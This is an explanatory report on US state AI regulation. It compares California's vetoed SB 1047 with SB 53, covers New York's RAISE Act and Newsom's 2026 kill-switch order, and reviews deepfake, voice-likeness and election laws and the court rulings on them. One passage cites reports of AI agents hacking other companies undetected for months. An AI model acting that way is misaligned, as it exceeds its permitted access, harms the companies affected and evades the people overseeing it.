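After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts to recommend a different approach. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for his next bill, *SB 53*. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law has no cost test, and its heaviest duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

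| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage from specified causes, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Written, published and binding | Written, published and binding |
| Bar on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
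| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency | The legislature |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry. Two analyses by legislative staff show some of the changes. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, compared with $500 million in the final law. By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, legislators had also removed a provision that let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. The state's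 technology department now sends the legislature recommendations once a year.

On this point, SB 53 is harder to adapt than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed partly for being inflexible. However, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that SB 53 directs the department to consider whether the law's definitions still fit developers "at the frontier". Kaplan's figures give the department a good reason to recommend a lower number.

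SB 53's penalties are small for the companies concerned. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But the penalties are easier to impose, because a company can be penalized for a late report without the attorney general having to show that anyone was harmed.

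Supporters describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out the law, explains that it leaves risk management to the companies and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The text provides more clearly for trust than for verification. It does not require an annual audit, which would have been the most direct way to check what companies say about themselves.

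New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to drop that prohibition and bring most of the act into line with SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its financial services department. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

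Illinois followed in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that the laws of all three states center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling developers which tests to run, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which would have let developers write their own protocols and then held them to reasonable care.

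### Newsom returns to the vetoed ideas

By September 2026 the evidence Newsom had asked for was accumulating. The preamble to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. In the order, Newsom asked state officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent checks on developers' safety reports, and inspectors based inside the largest labs. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order did not itself require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

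Earlier that month Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organizations to assess AI models. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls these organizations "effectively super-auditors". The state has until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria.

The recommendations came out on November 18 and in some respects go further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training as well as before release. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while the new proposal would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Most of this needs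 new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to the next governor and legislature.

### The bills Newsom signed in 2024

In his veto message, Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI. They included laws on digital replicas of performers and on election deepfakes. Another, SB 896, required the state's emergency services office to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including any that could lead to mass casualties. But none of these laws required developers to prevent such harm, so they were not a substitute for SB 1047. Three others use different criteria to determine whom they cover.

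AB 2013 has no size threshold. Any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must describe the training data on its website if it released or substantially modified the system on or after January 1, 2022. The developer must disclose, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. This could help an author who suspects that a company trained a model on their books, but the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a company can comply without naming any books. The law also sets no penalty of its own. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law exposed trade secrets and compelled speech, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend it.

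SB 942 covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether the system made an image, video or audio clip. They must also put a hidden marker in such content and give users the option of a visible label. The law does not cover text. Each tool only has to recognize its own provider's output, so someone with a suspicious video might need to try several. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 law, AB 853, moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026 and added later duties for large online platforms and camera makers.

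Like Colorado's act, SB 1120 regulates particular uses of AI, but it covers only one, health insurers' reviews of whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may use AI in these reviews, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on data about groups. The law took effect on January 1, 2025.

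A doctor can sign off on a denial without reviewing it carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim in a computer-assisted review system. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation, so approving denials at that speed would break the law, but state regulators would have to discover the violation. The law also leaves out many patients, because large employers often pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

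## Regulating imitation: Tennessee's voice law and the election deepfake laws

Laws against specific kinds of fakes avoid much of what made Colorado's act and SB 1047 contentious. The victim of a cloned voice or a fake nude is easy to identify, a court can compare the fake with what the person actually said or did, and legislators don't have to predict which systems will be dangerous. Both parties can vote for such laws. By early February 2024, nearly half of the AI bills before state legislatures dealt with deepfakes, and lawmakers in 33 states had proposed bills on AI in elections, according to Axios.

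Regulating fakes is difficult because they are also speech, and the First Amendment protects much false speech, especially about politicians. Courts have so far been much harder on the election laws than on the others.

### Sexual deepfakes

In February 2024, South Dakota's governor signed a law that sets mandatory prison sentences for people who create, distribute or possess AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. California passed a similar law that year, AB 1831. Another California law, SB 926, made it a crime to create and distribute a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person if doing so causes serious distress and the distributor should have known it would. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request.

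The Constitution limits these laws. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child and were not obscene. State laws are therefore most likely to survive a constitutional challenge when the image shows a real child or is legally obscene.

In May 2026, Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. The state can fine companies that enable it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued five days before the ban took effect on August 1, and a federal judge twice refused to suspend the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge's view that a company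 that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. That reasoning concerns xAI's timing and doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Copyright protects a recording of a singer but not the sound of the singer's voice, so a new song in a cloned voice may not infringe any copyright. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated Drake and the Weeknd. It drew millions of plays before streaming services removed it. Musicians and record labels wanted a law that protected voices.

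Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, extended people's existing rights over their names and likenesses to their voices, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains. It passed both chambers unanimously, according to *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk* by the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman (2024). Governor Bill Lee signed it in March 2024, and it took effect on July 1. In *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024), the Governor's Office argued for the law on economic grounds, saying that music supports more than 61,000 jobs in the state and adds $5.8 billion to its economy.

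Tennessee's law, reproduced in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), gives everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice. It defines a voice as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. A singer can sue a producer who releases a song using a clone of the singer's voice if the producer knew the singer had not agreed, even if the producer is not selling anything. The state's older rule against using a person's likeness in advertising or fundraising without consent now also covers voices.

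A record label with an exclusive contract can also sue, apparently even if the singer objects. Heirs can sue after the singer's death. Their exclusive right lasts at least ten years. After that, it ends once they go two years without using the voice or likeness commercially, so an estate that keeps selling records could hold the right indefinitely.

The act lists exceptions for news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, among others. But they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", which would protect those uses anyway, so a comedian learns little from the list about whether a particular impression is safe. The act's definition of a voice doesn't mention AI, so it could also cover human impressionists.

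### The dispute over tools

The act also makes a software supplier liable if the software's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, and the supplier knows that the person has not authorized its distribution. The argument for this clause is that the uploader of a fake song may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages, while the company behind the software is easier to find and can stop many fakes at once.

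The objection is that the clause may cover far more than software built to imitate one star. It could apply to a general voice-cloning service, which copies real people's voices even though it isn't designed to copy anyone in particular. Read literally, the clause's wording about producing a person's photograph could even cover cameras. If courts read the clause broadly, it could discourage companies from offering tools that narrators use to license their own voices, or that patients use to preserve a voice they are losing to illness.

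The knowledge requirement rules out the most absurd results, such as liability for a camera maker that knows nothing about any particular picture. It gives less protection to a cloning service that has received a complaint, because the service then knows of at least one unauthorized voice and the act provides no procedure for dealing with it. Legislators could have limited the clause to tools that a company markets for unauthorized imitation. No court appears to have ruled on the clause's scope.

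People have also had some success challenging voice cloning under older laws. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's privacy and consumer laws against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI clones of their voices.

California wrote narrower laws for performers. It already barred the use of a living person's voice in advertising without consent. AB 2602, passed in 2024, covers contracts in which performers sign away the right to a digital replica. Such a clause is unenforceable if the replica would replace work the performer would have done in person, the contract doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer on the matter. Even a vague clause is therefore probably enforceable if the performer's lawyer negotiated it.

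Under AB 1836, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without the estate's consent owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as satire and documentaries. Both laws took effect in January 2025, and neither makes toolmakers liable the way Tennessee's law does. They cover fewer fakes, but a software company can more easily tell whether it is breaking them.

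### Bans and labels in election laws

By January 2026 more than half the states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that The Washington Times (2026) reported. Some of these laws ban deceptive fakes near an election, while others allow them if a label says the content is fake or made with AI.

California passed both a ban and a labeling law in 2024. AB 2839 banned many deceptive fakes of candidates, election officials and voting equipment, while AB 2355 requires political committees to label advertisements that AI has generated or substantially altered. Florida and Wisconsin also passed labeling laws for political advertising. Hawaii's Act 191 is in practice a labeling law that applies to everyone, because its ban exempts any fake that carries the required label.

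The table compares AB 2839 and Act 191 with a 2023 Minnesota law that doesn't allow a label as a defense.

| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a label make the fake legal? | Mainly for satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Yes | No |
| When it applies | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | February of an election year to the general election | 90 days before a party convention, or once absentee voting starts |
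| State of mind | Knows the content is false or is reckless about it | Reckless about harming a candidate or changing votes | Knows it is a deepfake or is reckless about that, and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the election |
| Satire | Exempt if labeled | No exception | No exception |
| Who is liable | Distributors, including people who repost | Distributors, with exemptions for most broadcasters and platforms | Distributors |
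| Who can enforce it | Officials, candidates and anyone who received the fake | Officials, the person depicted, candidates and voter groups | Prosecutors, with injunctions available to the person depicted and to candidates |

Suppose a comedian who works for no campaign uses a realistic AI voice to make a video of a candidate for governor promising to tax surfboards. The comedian posts it without a label 30 days before the general election.

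California's AB 2839 would apply if a reasonable person could take the video for an authentic recording and it was likely to hurt the candidate. Anyone who received the video could then sue the comedian for damages and legal fees. To qualify for the satire exemption, the comedian would have to add a statement that the video had been manipulated for satire or parody, in letters as large as any other text in it.

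Under Hawaii's act, posting the video, even as a joke, would be a petty misdemeanor if a reasonable viewer might believe it and the comedian recklessly ignored the risk of changing votes. A label would have to stay on screen throughout the video, and if the comedian had adapted existing footage, the post would also have to cite the original. California's AB 2355 would not apply, because the comedian isn't a political committee.

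### How much harm election deepfakes did

Legislators' favorite example was a robocall that thousands of New Hampshire voters received two days before the state's January 2024 primary. It imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November, so the call was a lie about how elections work as well as an impersonation.

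Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules against faking caller ID, and a phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. The case supports both sides of the debate over whether deepfake laws are needed, since regulators could act without one but the state failed to convict a man who admitted commissioning the call.

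There is less evidence that deepfakes had much effect on the 2024 elections as a whole. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from around the world that WIRED had collected. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78, and judged that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections.

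Both figures probably miss some fakes. WIRED could collect only cases that somebody had noticed, and Meta had an interest in playing down the problem. A convincing fake sent through private messages might appear in neither count. Voice and video generators have also improved greatly since 2024. The studies therefore suggest that legislators overestimated the immediate danger, but they are weaker evidence that deepfakes will remain a minor problem.

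### Why the courts blocked California's ban

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad, labeled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it, and Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* that he sued on September 17, minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839.

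Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law on October 2, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). He gave his full reasons in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

California argued that the law covered only content that looked like an authentic record, and that such fakes resemble fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Mendez answered that those categories generally require actual harm, while AB 2839 covered content "reasonably likely" to cause it. The law also applied only to fakes that hurt a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, not to flattering ones. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

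Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest and cited the New Hampshire robocall. But he found that the state had not shown why existing laws, fact-checking and replies from other speakers would fail. He suggested that legislators could instead target lies about when, where or how to vote, or allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue. A law against lies about voting could cover the New Hampshire call without restricting the Harris parody.

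The state's best reply was that other remedies are too slow. Its expert testified that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract them, and a defamation suit is unlikely to finish before election day. Mendez gave this argument too little weight, but it could not have saved a law this broad. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position, and a comedian could hardly be expected to know what the law covered if the state could not tell.

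California also compared its satire label to the disclosures that campaign donors must make. Mendez found that the required text could fill the screen and that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". His injunction protects only the plaintiffs, so the comedian in the example could still be sued in California, though the suit would probably fail.

### Why labels failed as well

Hawaii's act avoided one of these problems by offering the same label exemption to everyone. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, challenged the act. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of the governor holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels".

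The state argued that obvious satire fell outside the law because no reasonable viewer would believe it. The judge noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news. She held that making people label political speech changes what they say, so the exemption had to pass strict scrutiny. The state's concession that the law could cover a private message to one person also mattered.

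Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching voters to recognize deepfakes would help, but said it would take more resources than a ban. The judge replied that a state can't restrict speech to save resources. She barred the state officials from enforcing the act at all, three days before its 2026 election period was due to begin.

In September 2026, a Montana judge reached a similar result over a 2025 law that required labels on negative political advertisements containing AI content, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes. A political committee had sent out flyers that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates, three of whom complained to the state. The judge found that the law favored some viewpoints and was not narrow enough, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* (2026).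 The injunction is preliminary and covers only the plaintiffs.

AB 2355 has a better chance than these laws of surviving a court challenge. It covers only political committees, which already have to disclose who pays for their advertisements, and it applies whether an advertisement attacks a candidate or praises one. Its limit to political advertising may not be enough, however, because the plaintiff in the Montana case was also a political committee.

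### Platforms and the Minnesota exception

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X and the video site Rumble sued under Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post.

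Mendez agreed with them. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) bars California from enforcing the law against either company. It rests on Section 230 preemption and doesn't decide whether the law violated free speech rights. California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other platforms with the same immunity, then appealed in September 2025. The two sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, but the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

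Minnesota's ban has survived, mostly because of who challenged it and when. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because his labeled parodies didn't meet the law's definition of a deepfake. She also threw out testimony from the state's expert on misinformation, who had used AI to help draft it and cited articles that didn't exist.

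Franson had standing but waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. In February 2026 a federal appeals court held that this delay justified refusing one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X separately challenged the law under Section 230. The judge rejected that challenge in December 2025 because X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes to influence an election, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported.

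None of these rulings decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment. The ban has no exception for satire and no defense for labeled deepfakes, so a court that followed the reasoning of the California and Hawaii judges would probably strike it down. But those decisions don't bind courts in Minnesota, and the Minnesota ban is narrower than Hawaii's act in one respect, because it requires that the distributor intend to hurt a candidate or influence an election.
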